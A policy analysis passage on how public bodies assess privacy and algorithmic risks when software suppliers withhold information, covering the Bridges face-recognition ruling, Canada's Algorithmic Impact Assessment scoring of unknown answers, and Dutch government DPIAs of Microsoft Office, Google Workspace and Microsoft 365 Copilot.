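English judges had already considered whether a supplier's confidentiality excuses its customer. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on the force's use of live face recognition at public events and in shopping streets. The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, compared each passing face with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds on appeal.

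One of those grounds was bias. Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and face recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, often because of the faces used to train it. An NEC manager testified that the training set contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. But NEC kept the details confidential, so nobody outside the company could check this. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that without access to the training data he could not comment on whether the system discriminated.

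The court accepted that NEC's commercial reasons might be understandable, but they did not excuse the force, because its equality duty was "non-delegable", meaning that it could not pass the duty on to a supplier. South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. That failure broke the law, although the judges did not find that the software was biased.

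The force did have some figures of its own, from the 290 alerts the system had produced over about a year. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66 per cent), as were 84 of the 102 for women (82 per cent). The force attributed the gap to two faces on the watchlist that tended to produce false matches. The court objected that these figures covered only people who had triggered an alert. To measure bias, the force would also have needed to know how many men and women, and how many people of each ethnic group, had walked past the cameras. It almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match, which protected their privacy but made this calculation impossible.

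South Wales Police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court found this insufficient, because people make mistakes in recognising faces too.

The DPIA failed for a different reason, which full cooperation from NEC would not have fixed. The force wrote it on the assumption that scanning faces did not infringe the right to private life. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so using the system was not "in accordance with the law". Because the DPIA started from a mistaken assumption, it did not properly assess the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with them.

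The ruling did not force NEC to disclose its training data, and the force later returned to using the technology. In the meantime, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software on volunteers. In 2023, it reported no statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups at the setting the police used, but more false matches for Black people at less strict settings. The independent test therefore resolved much of the question that NEC's confidentiality had left open, and showed which setting to use.

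### Why a high risk need not stop a project

In both countries, the police faced the legal consequences, although the suppliers had the missing information. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, not NEC. The ICO gave the Scottish authority a list of things to correct and gave Microsoft none. A supplier in this position loses by withholding information only if customers are prepared to go elsewhere.

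The Scottish authority did not think it could switch to another supplier. It shares its IT with Police Scotland, which was following a national programme built around Microsoft's products. Police forces had negotiated a common discount that the two Scottish organisations could not have obtained alone. The authority thought another supplier was unlikely to offer a similar package, and expected that using several suppliers would cost more and be harder to manage. These are serious reasons, but most of them existed before the DPIA was written, so Microsoft had little reason to fear losing the contract over a poor result.

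Other police forces had also weakened the authority's position by asking for less information, since a supplier can ignore one persistent customer more easily than 30. Computer Weekly found in 2020 that 29 of 30 forces in the first rollout of Microsoft 365 had not completed their own DPIA. Many had relied on one written centrally for the national programme.

The authority's own data protection adviser then argued that serious harm was unlikely, because police forces, the Home Office and the ICO had used Microsoft's cloud for years without trouble. She also warned that failing to keep up with systems for sharing information might itself lead to deaths. That warning deserves weight, but her first argument is weaker because a customer might never hear of an incident. An American court can order Microsoft to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer, as the authority acknowledged elsewhere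 in the DPIA.

A high risk score doesn't automatically stop a project either, and organisations don't always wait for the consultation it should trigger. Police Scotland signed off its DPIA for Axon's evidence system on 19 January 2023 with two unresolved high risks, which a senior manager had accepted. The next day, the ICO warned that the force could not go ahead with any remaining high risk until it had consulted the regulator. The pilot, due to start on 24 January, went ahead with real people's data. The force did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether it had formally consulted the ICO.

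The authority did consult about Microsoft 365. The short DPIA includes an action to tell Police Scotland that the authority had reservations about the project's legality, understood the need for progress, and would leave the final decision to the force. The ICO replied that each controller had to assure itself that the risks were acceptable.

The authority believed that the existing law did not allow police to use services like Microsoft 365 in this way, although the ICO disagreed. Parliament relaxed the restrictions on sending police data abroad through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. Computer Weekly describes the Act as removing requirements that the large cloud companies had been unable to meet. The authority expected the Act to solve only part of its problem. The rest depended on Microsoft signing the new code of conduct, and the authority thought Microsoft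 might refuse because it regarded the section 59 requirements as its customers' responsibility.

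## How unknown answers change a risk score

The Scottish authority had to rate the impact of a risk without knowing where its data would go, and it had no rule for handling the missing facts. Canada's AIA has such a rule, and because the form turns answers into points, anyone can work out how the rule affects the result. Sometimes the rule determines whether a human has to make the final decision about an applicant.

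### Scoring in Canada's AIA

The form's official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, explains the scoring. A project's raw impact score is the total of its points on 65 risk questions, up to a maximum of 169. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the effects on people and the environment up to 52. The rest of the points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

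Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as testing the data for bias and letting people challenge a decision. The tool doesn't subtract these points from the risk score one by one. Instead, it takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score if the department has at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points. Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, a department with 62 points gets the whole reduction and a department with 61 gets none. If R is the raw impact score and M the safeguard points, then:

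- score = R, if M is 61 or less
- score = 0.85 × R, if M is 62 or more

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent, level II 26 to 50, level III 51 to 75, and level IV 76 and above.

The guide instructs departments to "select the lowest score option for the question" when they don't know the answer. On a risk question, the lowest option is the least risky one, so a missing fact about the system can lower the score. On a safeguard question, though, the lowest option usually means that the safeguard doesn't exist, so the department gets no credit.

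Even the lowest option can add points to the score. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses an older version of the form, shows the points for each answer. Answering "no" to whether the algorithm would be a trade secret added nothing, but answering "little to no impact" on people's rights added one point.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a federal department buys a tool that approves or refuses applications for a training grant. If the department answers every question, the tool scores 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent, which is level III. The department has too few safeguards to qualify for the 15 per cent reduction.

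Suppose the supplier refuses to explain the algorithm. True answers to the questions in that area would have added 12 of the 15 possible points. The department follows the guide and picks the lowest options, which in this example are all worth zero. The score falls to 78, or 46 per cent, and the tool drops to level II. If the department had to pick the highest options instead, the score would be 93, or 55 per cent, and the tool would stay at level III.

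| What the department knows | Score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything; too few safeguards for the reduction | 90 | 53% | III |
| Nothing about the algorithm; lowest options; too few safeguards | 78 | 46% | II |
| Nothing about the algorithm; highest options; too few safeguards | 93 | 55% | III |
| Everything; enough safeguards for the reduction | 76.5 | 45% | II |

The supplier in the bottom row answers every question and offers strong safeguards, but it scores almost the same as the supplier that refused to explain its algorithm and offers weak safeguards.

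The example slightly exaggerates the effect, because a refusal gives the department some information. The form has questions about whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is difficult to explain, and a department that has just been refused information can probably answer "yes" to both. If each "yes" were worth three points, the score would be 84, or 49.7 per cent, which is still level II.

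Unknown answers about the algorithm can't change a system's score much, since that area makes up only 9 per cent of the total. They matter when the score is near a boundary between levels, as the grant tool's is. Data questions make up 33 per cent of the total, which is more than the range of a single level. The department can answer many of these itself, such as whether the tool uses personal information, but it may need the supplier to say who collected the training data and whether that data is biased.

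Missing facts about safeguards can instead raise the score sharply. Suppose the department has 63 safeguard points, two of them for records showing which version of the tool made each decision. If the supplier won't confirm that these records exist, the department drops to 61 points and loses the reduction. The tool's score then rises from 76.5 to 90, which moves it from level II to level III.

### What changes between level II and level III

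The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level. In the 2023 version, a level II system may decide cases without direct human involvement. At level III, a human must make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system before it runs. While level II requires only documentation of the design, level III also requires staff to complete training courses. The department must then publish a plain-language description of the system and have a plan for when it is unavailable.

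The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the amendments, still required a human decision and the deputy head's approval at level III. It also proposed that level III training recur and cover the system's technical side.

Because the supplier did not explain how the algorithm works, the department may let the grant tool refuse applicants without a human making the final decision. If the department had known how it worked, a member of staff would have had to decide. It makes little sense to require less human control when the department knows less about the system.

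### How the tool records an unknown

As its developers describe it, the tool's code has no special treatment for missing answers. In the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*, a public copy of the code for a prototype of the AIA, each answer's name ends in its number of points. In the sample question, "yes" is item1-3 (three points) and "no" is item2-0 (zero points). Whoever writes a question would have to choose a number for an "unsure" answer too.

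Some questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment now let departments answer that they don't know. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), an autumn draft of the questions, let departments say they were unsure whether the data represented the people the system would serve. The Secretariat's 2025 document of the same title, from the following spring, added "unsure" answers to questions about bias in the training data and consultation with the people affected. It also added "unknown" to a question about what proportion of clients the system would be used on. Each of these answers comes with a request to explain why the department doesn't know. The text doesn't list the points, so readers can't tell from it whether "unsure" scores like the safest answer, the riskiest one or something in between.

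For most of the other questions, a department that doesn't know the answer still has to pick one. It might select "no" because it has checked, or because the guide requires the lowest option when it doesn't know, and the published form would show the same word and the same points either way. An early paper on the tool, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, set the aim that users should "see exactly where you accrue risk". They can't do that when a zero can mean either low risk or no information. Nor can anyone count how often unknown answers have lowered a project's level, unless departments explain their choices in the text boxes.

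The guide gives no reason for the rule, but one possible reason is timing. Departments complete the AIA at the beginning of the design phase, when many details are still undecided, and again before the system goes into use. If every undecided detail counted as the worst case, a project might have to plan for heavy duties that it would never need. A low provisional score does less harm if the second assessment corrects it.

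That defence doesn't cover a closed product. The supplier's algorithm is likely to still be secret at the second assessment, and the instruction has no exception for the final version. A low score matters even in the design phase, because the department uses the result to plan its safeguards. If the score rises later, the department may have to add a human decision-maker to a process it built without one.

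Departments can reduce the number of unknowns by questioning vendors earlier. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that some opaque technologies could make it harder to release the information the directive requires. They point to government guidance that recommends talking to vendors while completing the AIA. A vendor has more reason to answer before the department signs the contract.

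Outside reviewers could also catch an answer that is too low. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), peer review includes an assessment of the AIA and its supporting documents. But the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review only from level II. A system that would score 45 points with full answers (27 per cent) is at level II. If the answers worth five of those points are unknown, it scores 40 (24 per cent), falls to level I and no longer needs a peer review, the check most likely to expose the unknown answers.

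Even an answer that a department thinks it knows may deserve outside review. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports an early criticism of the AIA, that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The older form from Employment and Social Development Canada is an example. It covers a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, used to sort recalculations of unemployment benefits by whether the payment is likely to change. The department answered that the process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations when required. Both answers may be defensible, since staff can understand a method in general without being able to explain a particular result. The system scored 30 points, which put it at level I, so it needed no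 peer review.

### The UK regulator's opposite assumption

The ICO advised the Scottish authority to assume that Microsoft would use every sub-processor on its list and to choose safeguards accordingly. This advice is nearly the opposite of Canada's rule.

The letter, which the Scottish Police Authority released, explains that "should" marks advice the ICO expects organisations to follow unless they have a good reason not to. An organisation that takes another approach must be able to show that this approach also complies with the law. The ICO may treat a failure to follow its recommendations as an aggravating factor if it later considers enforcement.

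An authority can assume the worst and still go ahead with the project. The ICO wrote that risks "do not need to be entirely eliminated", and that the authority could consider the system's benefits and the difficulty of reducing the risks. Assuming the worst is most useful when one safeguard works against every possibility. For instance, if the authority encrypts its files and keeps the key, it matters much less which contractor stores them.

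With this approach, the worst case is only as complete as the supplier's list. A worst case built from the pages Microsoft sent to Police Scotland would have missed most of the countries with possible remote access. Canada's form doesn't have this problem, because every scored question has a fixed set of options and the highest score is known in advance.

### Best case, worst case or a range

The choice of rule also affects whether a supplier has a reason to answer. Suppose two suppliers, Alder and Birch, sell competing versions of the grant tool. Each version scores 78 points on the questions the department can answer, and neither supplier will discuss its algorithm. True answers to the remaining questions would add 2 points to Alder's score and 15 to Birch's.

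Under Canada's best-case rule, both tools score 78 and are at level II. Birch's supplier has a reason not to answer, since the truth would move the tool to level III. Alder's supplier has nothing to gain from answering either, because its tool's score would rise to 80. A supplier can never lower its tool's score by answering a risk question, so the rule rewards suppliers for keeping quiet about how their systems work. It also rewards them for disclosing safeguards, since a department can't claim credit for measures it doesn't know about.

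Under a worst-case rule, both tools score 93 and are at level III. Alder can lower its score to 80 (47 per cent) and return to level II by answering, and its customers would then not have to pay staff to make every final decision. Birch gains nothing by answering, but once Alder has answered, customers may wonder why Birch hasn't.

This pressure works only if the supplier cares about the score, which Microsoft had little reason to do in Scotland. A supplier may also prefer a worse score to revealing a valuable secret. If the supplier doesn't know the answer either, a worst-case rule gives it a reason to run the missing test. But if nobody can explain the model, the supplier can't lower the score by cooperating. The form may also count this problem twice, since it already has a question about whether the algorithm is difficult to explain.

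A common objection to worst-case scoring is that it makes closed systems look alike. Alder's tool is much less risky than Birch's, but a department that scores both at 93 can't tell which is safer. If every product on the market is closed, they all get the maximum algorithm score, and staff may come to treat a high score as a formality. Departments would also spend money on human decisions for systems that don't need them.

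This is a real drawback, but it applies equally to the best-case rule, which gives both tools 78. Neither rule can separate two products on facts that nobody has disclosed. The best-case rule may let Birch's tool run with too little oversight, while the worst-case rule may burden Alder's with too much. For a system that can refuse people a grant, too little oversight is usually the worse mistake, because a missing safeguard can harm applicants, whereas unneeded oversight means the department pays for extra staff.

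A department could also calculate both scores and publish the range. If K is the total for the known answers, L the total of the lowest options for the unknown questions and H the total of the highest, the score must lie between K + L and K + H. For both tools, the range is 78 to 93, or 46 to 55 per cent, so a reader can see that the level depends on what the supplier hasn't disclosed. The same method can put limits on the result of a bias audit when some people's sex or ethnicity is missing.

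A range also shows which unknowns are worth pursuing. If the known answers had come to 50 points, the score would lie between 50 and 65 points, or 30 to 38 per cent. The system would be at level II whatever the supplier answered, so the department could spend its time on other questions.

Ranges become less useful as the number of unknowns grows. Twenty missing answers are unlikely to all be the worst possible, so the top of the range may be far above any realistic score. On the Scottish authority's scale, a risk that is certain to occur but has an unknown impact could score anywhere from 5 to 25. Reporting that range is more honest than giving the single figure of 15 in the DPIA, but it would have given the authority little help in deciding what to do.

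A range doesn't settle which duties apply, either. If the department applies the duties for the lower end, suppliers have the same reason to stay silent as they do now. It could instead apply those for the upper end until the supplier answers. Staff would then make the final decisions with both grant tools at first. Alder could end this requirement for its customers by answering the questions about its algorithm and letting the department check the answers.

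## Testing a closed product from outside

A customer can check some of a supplier's answers by watching what the product does. Since 2018, the Dutch central government has paid Privacy Company, a consultancy in The Hague, to do this with office software from Microsoft and Google, and it has published many of the firm's reports in English. The government office in charge, SLM Rijk, is part of the Ministry of Justice and Security. It negotiates with large software suppliers for ministries, the police, the courts and the tax authority, which together have about 300,000 workstations.

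Most of these DPIAs focus on diagnostic data, the supplier's records of how people use its product. Software on the user's computer sends some of this data automatically, which is called telemetry. The rest is in logs on the supplier's servers. A single record might show only that an employee opened Word at 9.02 and looked up a spelling, but months of records can reveal a good deal about how that person works.

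SLM Rijk calls its studies umbrella DPIAs. Each government body still has to assess its own use of the software, because SLM Rijk can't know what a particular prison or tax office keeps in its files.

### How the testers work

Nas and Terra (2019) give the fullest account of the method in *DPIA Windows 10 Enterprise v.1809 and preview v. 1903*. They wanted to know what Windows sends to Microsoft when an administrator chooses the lowest telemetry setting or blocks telemetry altogether.

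A government IT supplier began by setting up a test lab, where staff worked through four detailed scripts imitating the daily tasks of an average civil servant. They ran each session on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and saved its disk so that they could repeat any step. Testers who follow a script know exactly what the "user" did, so they can match an outgoing message to the action that caused it, but they learn nothing about actions outside the script. Microsoft's engineers could also add new kinds of telemetry message at any time without telling users, so a finding of no problems applies only to the version tested.

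While the scripts ran, and for three days afterwards, the lab recorded all traffic leaving the machines. Interception shows when data leaves and where it goes, so it can expose an undisclosed recipient, but it doesn't always show what the data contains. The lab couldn't read Microsoft's telemetry, which is encoded for security, so the testers used Microsoft's Diagnostic Data Viewer. They were therefore relying on a tool made by the company they were testing, although the traffic recording would have revealed any unexpected connections. Interception also disrupted the test by stopping the Mail, Weather and News apps from working.

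Traffic recordings don't show what a supplier's servers log internally. To get those logs, testers use the GDPR right of access, which lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. A tester uses the product under a test account and then requests the records, but the supplier decides what to hand over. *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) reports that Google left out its security logs and its records of cookies and visits to its web servers. Google explained that some security data could help attackers and that it couldn't reliably tell who was behind a cookie. Both reasons are plausible, but those records remain unexamined.

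Next, the testers compare what they captured with the supplier's documentation, which can reveal gaps. For example, Google's first description of one telemetry message covered two fields and didn't make clear that another field could contain text from a user's document. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the testers have seen only a sample of the traffic. The documentation also may not bind the supplier. Microsoft's technical pages gave specific purposes for Windows telemetry, while its contract allowed 16 broad ones, including personalised advertising.

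Some facts can only come from the supplier, such as why it collects certain data and how long it keeps them. SLM Rijk therefore asks the supplier questions and sends it the factual part of the report for comment. Microsoft first replied that it saw no mistakes in the Windows report, then sent corrections eleven days later. One correction was that, by default, Windows stores a user's activity history on the device but doesn't send it to Microsoft. Microsoft marked its reply confidential, so outsiders can read the corrected report but not the reply.

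SLM Rijk then negotiates changes to the product and the contract, and the testers retest the product after the supplier makes the changes. They can confirm that a setting is now off by default, but not that the supplier is keeping a promise about what it does with data on its own servers. The Dutch government has also negotiated audit rights to check such promises.

With Windows at its lowest setting, the testers saw very little personal data and no content from files or emails, and they found four low risks. Such reassuring results may become harder to obtain. Nas (2024) warns in *Onderwijs en Big Tech* that testers see less as more data moves to the cloud. A hospital with an AI hiring tool, for example, could record what leaves its own computers when a recruiter opens the tool, but not what the software company then passes to the model's owner, because that data travels between the two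 companies' servers.

### Microsoft Office, 2018 to 2020

The first public report covered the version of Office installed on civil servants' computers. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018) summarises it and calls the results alarming. Microsoft was sending telemetry from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook to the United States without telling users, and nobody could switch it off. Microsoft recorded events such as a user pressing the backspace key several times in a row. If someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft also collected the sentences before and after that word.

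The data stream was encoded, and Microsoft didn't yet offer a viewer for Office, so the testers couldn't inspect it. At a meeting in August 2018, Microsoft told SLM Rijk that Office telemetry contained 23,000 to 25,000 types of event, handled by 20 to 30 engineering teams. Windows had 1,000 to 1,200 types. The most striking figures in the report therefore came from the supplier, although the testers could hardly have known to ask for them without first establishing that Office had its own telemetry stream.

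Privacy Company identified eight high risks and disagreed with Microsoft about two basic definitions. Microsoft regarded itself as a processor for most of the data, but Privacy Company argued that Microsoft was acting as a controller, since it decided how long to keep the data and what to use it for, including any purpose it considered compatible with seven others. Microsoft also used "diagnostic data" to mean only telemetry from the installed software, while Privacy Company included server logs. In a negotiation, a promise about diagnostic data in Microsoft's sense would leave out those logs, which customers find hardest to inspect.

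Microsoft cooperated. While the testers were still writing, it developed "zero exhaust" settings to reduce telemetry, and SLM Rijk distributed them to government administrators. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2018), a letter to parliament, describes an improvement plan agreed on 26 October. Microsoft had until April 2019 to deliver changes for checking. If the changes fell short, SLM Rijk could take the case to the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

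Microsoft's fixes were mostly good enough. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), Microsoft had mitigated all eight risks in the installed version of Office. It had published detailed documentation, extended its data viewer to Office and let administrators choose the telemetry level. The new government contract made Microsoft a data processor, cut the purposes for which it could process data from eight to three, and banned it from using the data for advertising or profiling. The testers found no document text, usernames or email addresses in the remaining telemetry, although some messages gave the exact number of words and pictures in a file.

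The retest also turned up new problems. Administrators could choose a telemetry level called "Neither", which Microsoft had said would stop diagnostic data about the installed software, but the testers saw little difference between it and the next level up. Microsoft replied that it always collects two other kinds of diagnostic data, one about online features and the other about essential services such as licence checks. Privacy Company noted that Microsoft had published too little about either.

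Interception also revealed that at least three of the Office apps for iPhones and iPads were sending data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. Users had no way of knowing this. The data showed which employee had used which app and when. This wasn't very sensitive, but the marketing company wasn't bound by Microsoft's promises to the government. A questionnaire to Microsoft might never have uncovered this.

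SLM Rijk advised government bodies to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version of Office until Microsoft fixed them. The testers then retested both products, and the government published a 138-page reassessment in June 2020 (Rijksoverheid, *Data protection impact assessment Office 365 for the Web*, 2020).

### Google Workspace, 2020 to 2024

The Dutch central government was not yet using Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and the video-call program Meet, but wanted a possible alternative to Microsoft. In June 2020, the testers finished a DPIA that found ten high risks. Google made or promised changes over the following months, but Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021) reports that eight high risks would remain even if Google kept every promise.

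Most of the dispute was about Google's legal role. Google accepted that it was a processor for the content of emails and documents. For data about how employees used the service, it considered itself an independent controller and listed 17 of its own purposes. Privacy Company replied that Google received this usage data only because the government had entrusted Google with government documents, so Google had no right to choose new uses for the data. Google said it was willing to "assess the feasibility" of changing its role in the future.

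SLM Rijk asked the Data Protection Authority for a prior consultation in February 2021. Schools and universities, many of which already depended on Workspace, also asked for advice. Nas (2023) recounts in *Hands-on tips and tricks on conducting a DPIA and DTIA on BigTech* that in June the authority told them to stop using Workspace before the new school year if the problems weren't solved. In July, Google agreed to become a processor for the government's diagnostic data, with three permitted purposes. It kept the right to use some of the data for seven purposes of its own, such as billing and detecting abuse.

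The testers then checked whether Google had done what it agreed to do. By then, the list had grown to nine high risks, including transfers of data to countries outside the EU. In the final verification report of May 2024, Nas and Terra concluded that Google had mitigated each of the nine or reduced it to a low risk.

The evidence behind that conclusion varies in strength. The testers could see directly that personalised advertising was off by default for new accounts and that administrators could now open 30 kinds of log. They closed the first risk, that Google might use the content of documents for other purposes, based only on the contract. Google was also supposed to make its privacy terms permanently available to users. It hadn't finished, but the testers accepted its promise to do so by a date that the public report leaves out. The contract is valuable because the government can enforce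 it, but nobody had observed Google complying with it.

The tests had practical limits too. Google's new telemetry viewer covered only the past 24 hours. For older data, an administrator had to send Google a copy of an employee's access request and wait up to 30 days. The testers ran most tests on an education account with the strictest settings for children, although the report is about the version for large organisations. To compensate, they used screenshots from a company that had that version and asked Google whether the differences mattered.

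*New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) separately describes five new concerns that the testers found during this work. The telemetry viewer, which Google had built because of the first DPIA, showed that telemetry included text from the spelling checker and the name of a tester's wireless earphones. Google argued that it needed the spelling data to check that its suggestions worked, and said it kept the data for no more than 30 days. The testers found this convincing. Google conceded that it didn't need the earphones' name and agreed to stop collecting it.

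Another concern was a set of new writing aids based on machine learning, which Google pressed users to keep switched on. It wasn't clear whether the government's contract covered them until Google confirmed that it did. Google also set a cookie at login without giving users a choice, although its cookie policy listed advertising among the cookie's uses. Google replied that it didn't use the cookie for advertising within Workspace, and it rewrote a cookie notice to include a similar commitment.

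Google and the testers didn't settle their disagreement about surveys. A new test user saw seven screens of questions about personalised advertising. Google said the questions weren't commercial and that the contract let it survey users about its services. The testers read the contract as allowing only a voluntary feedback form. Google took no measures, so government bodies had to warn their staff not to answer.

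The last concern was whether Google used machine learning to search customers' files for previously unknown images of child abuse, a practice European regulators consider error-prone and too intrusive. Google said it looked only for known images. The testers couldn't verify this because the scanning happens on Google's servers. They marked the concern "High risk mitigated by statement Google", an unusually frank acknowledgment that they were relying on Google's statement.

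### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 to 2026

Copilot is an AI assistant built into Office that drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions using an organisation's documents. The magazine Computable reported that the first DPIA of Copilot, published in December 2024, was 213 pages long and identified four high risks. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, advised its members not to use Copilot for now. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT managers, took the same view.

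Three of the four risks came at least partly from missing information. Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico's* reports that it was unclear what Microsoft collected about people's use of Copilot, and that Microsoft's replies to access requests were incomplete and incomprehensible. It was also unclear how long Microsoft kept the data, according to *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025) by IBD, the information security service for Dutch municipalities. Part of the confusion was about required service data, which Microsoft's *Required service data* defines as data it needs to provide features and keep them secure and working.

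The fourth risk came from the product's behaviour. Copilot could produce false or incomplete information about people, and users might trust it too much to notice. Such errors are unlikely to benefit the people they describe, such as job applicants. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) contrasts SURF's concern with a Microsoft blog post that describes Copilot as sometimes right and at other times "usefully wrong".

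Microsoft responded with a letter of commitments, which Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. It promised that by 4 April 2025 it would limit how long it kept diagnostic data, explain more clearly what it collected, and work with SLM Rijk on access requests. On accuracy, it promised only to discuss an industry standard and investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's output themselves.

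Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists no high risks, two medium risks and nine low ones. Better information had helped resolve the problems with unclear data collection and access requests. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* adds that the testers intercepted Copilot's traffic and counted 208 types of telemetry event. Microsoft had expanded its documentation and explained that some fields in its replies to access requests were empty because it collected no data for them.

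The retention risk fell only to medium. Microsoft now had a clear limit of 18 months, but SURF considered this too long because someone might be able to work out whose records they were from so much detailed data. Knowing the limit is progress, since the two sides can now argue about whether 18 months is necessary, but more disclosure won't settle that disagreement.

Inaccurate output also remained a medium risk. When the testers asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent papers with different titles but the same source reference. Finding this kind of fault takes black-box testing, because intercepting traffic doesn't help. Testers can't tell from a handful of examples how often Copilot makes errors.

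The testers couldn't yet verify some of Microsoft's improvements. Microsoft had promised interface changes that would encourage users to check Copilot's answers, but the details were confidential and the changes hadn't been released. It had also added a "Workplace Harms" filter and published four sentences about it. Customers couldn't adjust the filter or switch it off, and they had little information about what it removed. SURF asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data and incorrect filtering. These complaints may reveal faults that a short test would miss.

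SLM Rijk had started a second study, on Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but stopped because it lacked suitable methods for evaluating them. Better access to Microsoft's records wouldn't have solved that problem.

*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, May 2026), Microsoft's account of the next reassessment, reports that SLM Rijk and SURF left their advice unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft disputes both risks. It argues that Copilot supports users rather than making decisions for them, so they should review what it writes, and that keeping diagnostic data for up to 18 months is lawful. It also says the filter protects employees by helping to stop Copilot from judging them on the basis of workplace messages. Advising users to review the output is reasonable, but it doesn't address SURF's original concern that people trust Copilot too much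 to check.

### Why the suppliers made changes

Buying power is the obvious explanation. Microsoft refused to show Scottish police its transfer assessments, and the police continued with the project. In the Netherlands, a poor result could cost Microsoft sales across the central government and the universities. In its letter about Copilot, Microsoft says it made the commitments to let SLM Rijk "advise positively" on adopting the product. Kimmijser now promotes Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full DPIA.

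But the number of workstations can't be the whole explanation. The central government had no Workspace accounts to cancel when it negotiated with Google, although Google could win a large customer and risked losing many schools. The government was also too dependent on Office to give it up in 2018. Even with this much buying power, it has not persuaded Microsoft to shorten the 18 months.

The regulator probably mattered a great deal. Microsoft introduced its Windows data viewer after the Data Protection Authority investigated Windows in 2017, and without the viewer the lab couldn't have read the telemetry two years later. After seven months of negotiation with Google, eight high risks remained. The company then accepted the role of processor within about seven weeks of the authority's warning to schools. The timing suggests that the warning had an effect, but doesn't prove that it was decisive,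 since talks were already under way.

Nas credits public pressure for Google's change of position. She led much of the testing and so isn't a neutral judge, but publication clearly had some value, because customers elsewhere in the EU learned from the English reports that the same risks applied to them. But publication itself can't have produced Microsoft's improvement plan, because the two sides agreed on it 12 days before the Office report came out. At most, Microsoft was responding to the prospect of publication.

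Technical skill let the negotiators make specific demands. Asking Google to stop collecting the names of people's earphones is easier than asking it for more transparency. Repeating the tests also mattered, because some of the most serious discoveries, including the apps' contact with the marketing company, came from later rounds. Neither would have achieved much without a customer or regulator that the supplier had reason to listen to. In 2019, the testers could show exactly which apps were involved, but until Microsoft acted, the government could only tell its staff not to use them.

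These conditions all occurred together, in one country and with one consultancy, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. Privacy Company also checked the fixes for problems it had found itself. That saved time, but a different team might have been less willing to accept a supplier's statement as a mitigation.

### What a small buyer could do

A hospital can get many of the benefits for free. The Dutch reports are public, and Microsoft made many of its technical changes to Office worldwide. The company also promised twice-yearly reports on its data collection (Mackie, 2019, *Office 365 ProPlus Transparency*). Any administrator of the business version can now choose a telemetry level and open the data viewer, and employees anywhere in the EU can ask for their own data. Recording traffic takes more skill, but a hospital could hire someone to do it for a few days.

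Other organisations can't copy the Dutch government's contract with Google so easily. Google normally acts as a controller for diagnostic data, and the government's stricter terms apply only to customers who have agreed to them. In 2019, Privacy Company warned other organisations that changing settings would reduce the risks in Microsoft's products, but that only Microsoft could eliminate the high risks. It advised them to negotiate through an umbrella body. Dutch schools, few of which had any bargaining power alone, did this with Google through SURF and SIVON, the equivalent cooperative for schools, which commissioned tests and negotiated for all of them.

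A customer without such a body may have to accept the supplier's terms. The ICO's *DPIA Microsoft Office 365* (2022), which covers the regulator's own use of the product, notes that Microsoft processes some personal data for its own business operations and that "by using their services we must accept that this processing takes place". It then reports what Microsoft says about limiting its use of the data.

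Microsoft also offers customers a ready-made form, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), which broadly follows the Irish regulator's sample and leaves customers responsible for the result. The form could save a hospital days of work describing the product. But a supplier has little reason to include findings like the invented references, so the hospital should read the Dutch reports as well.

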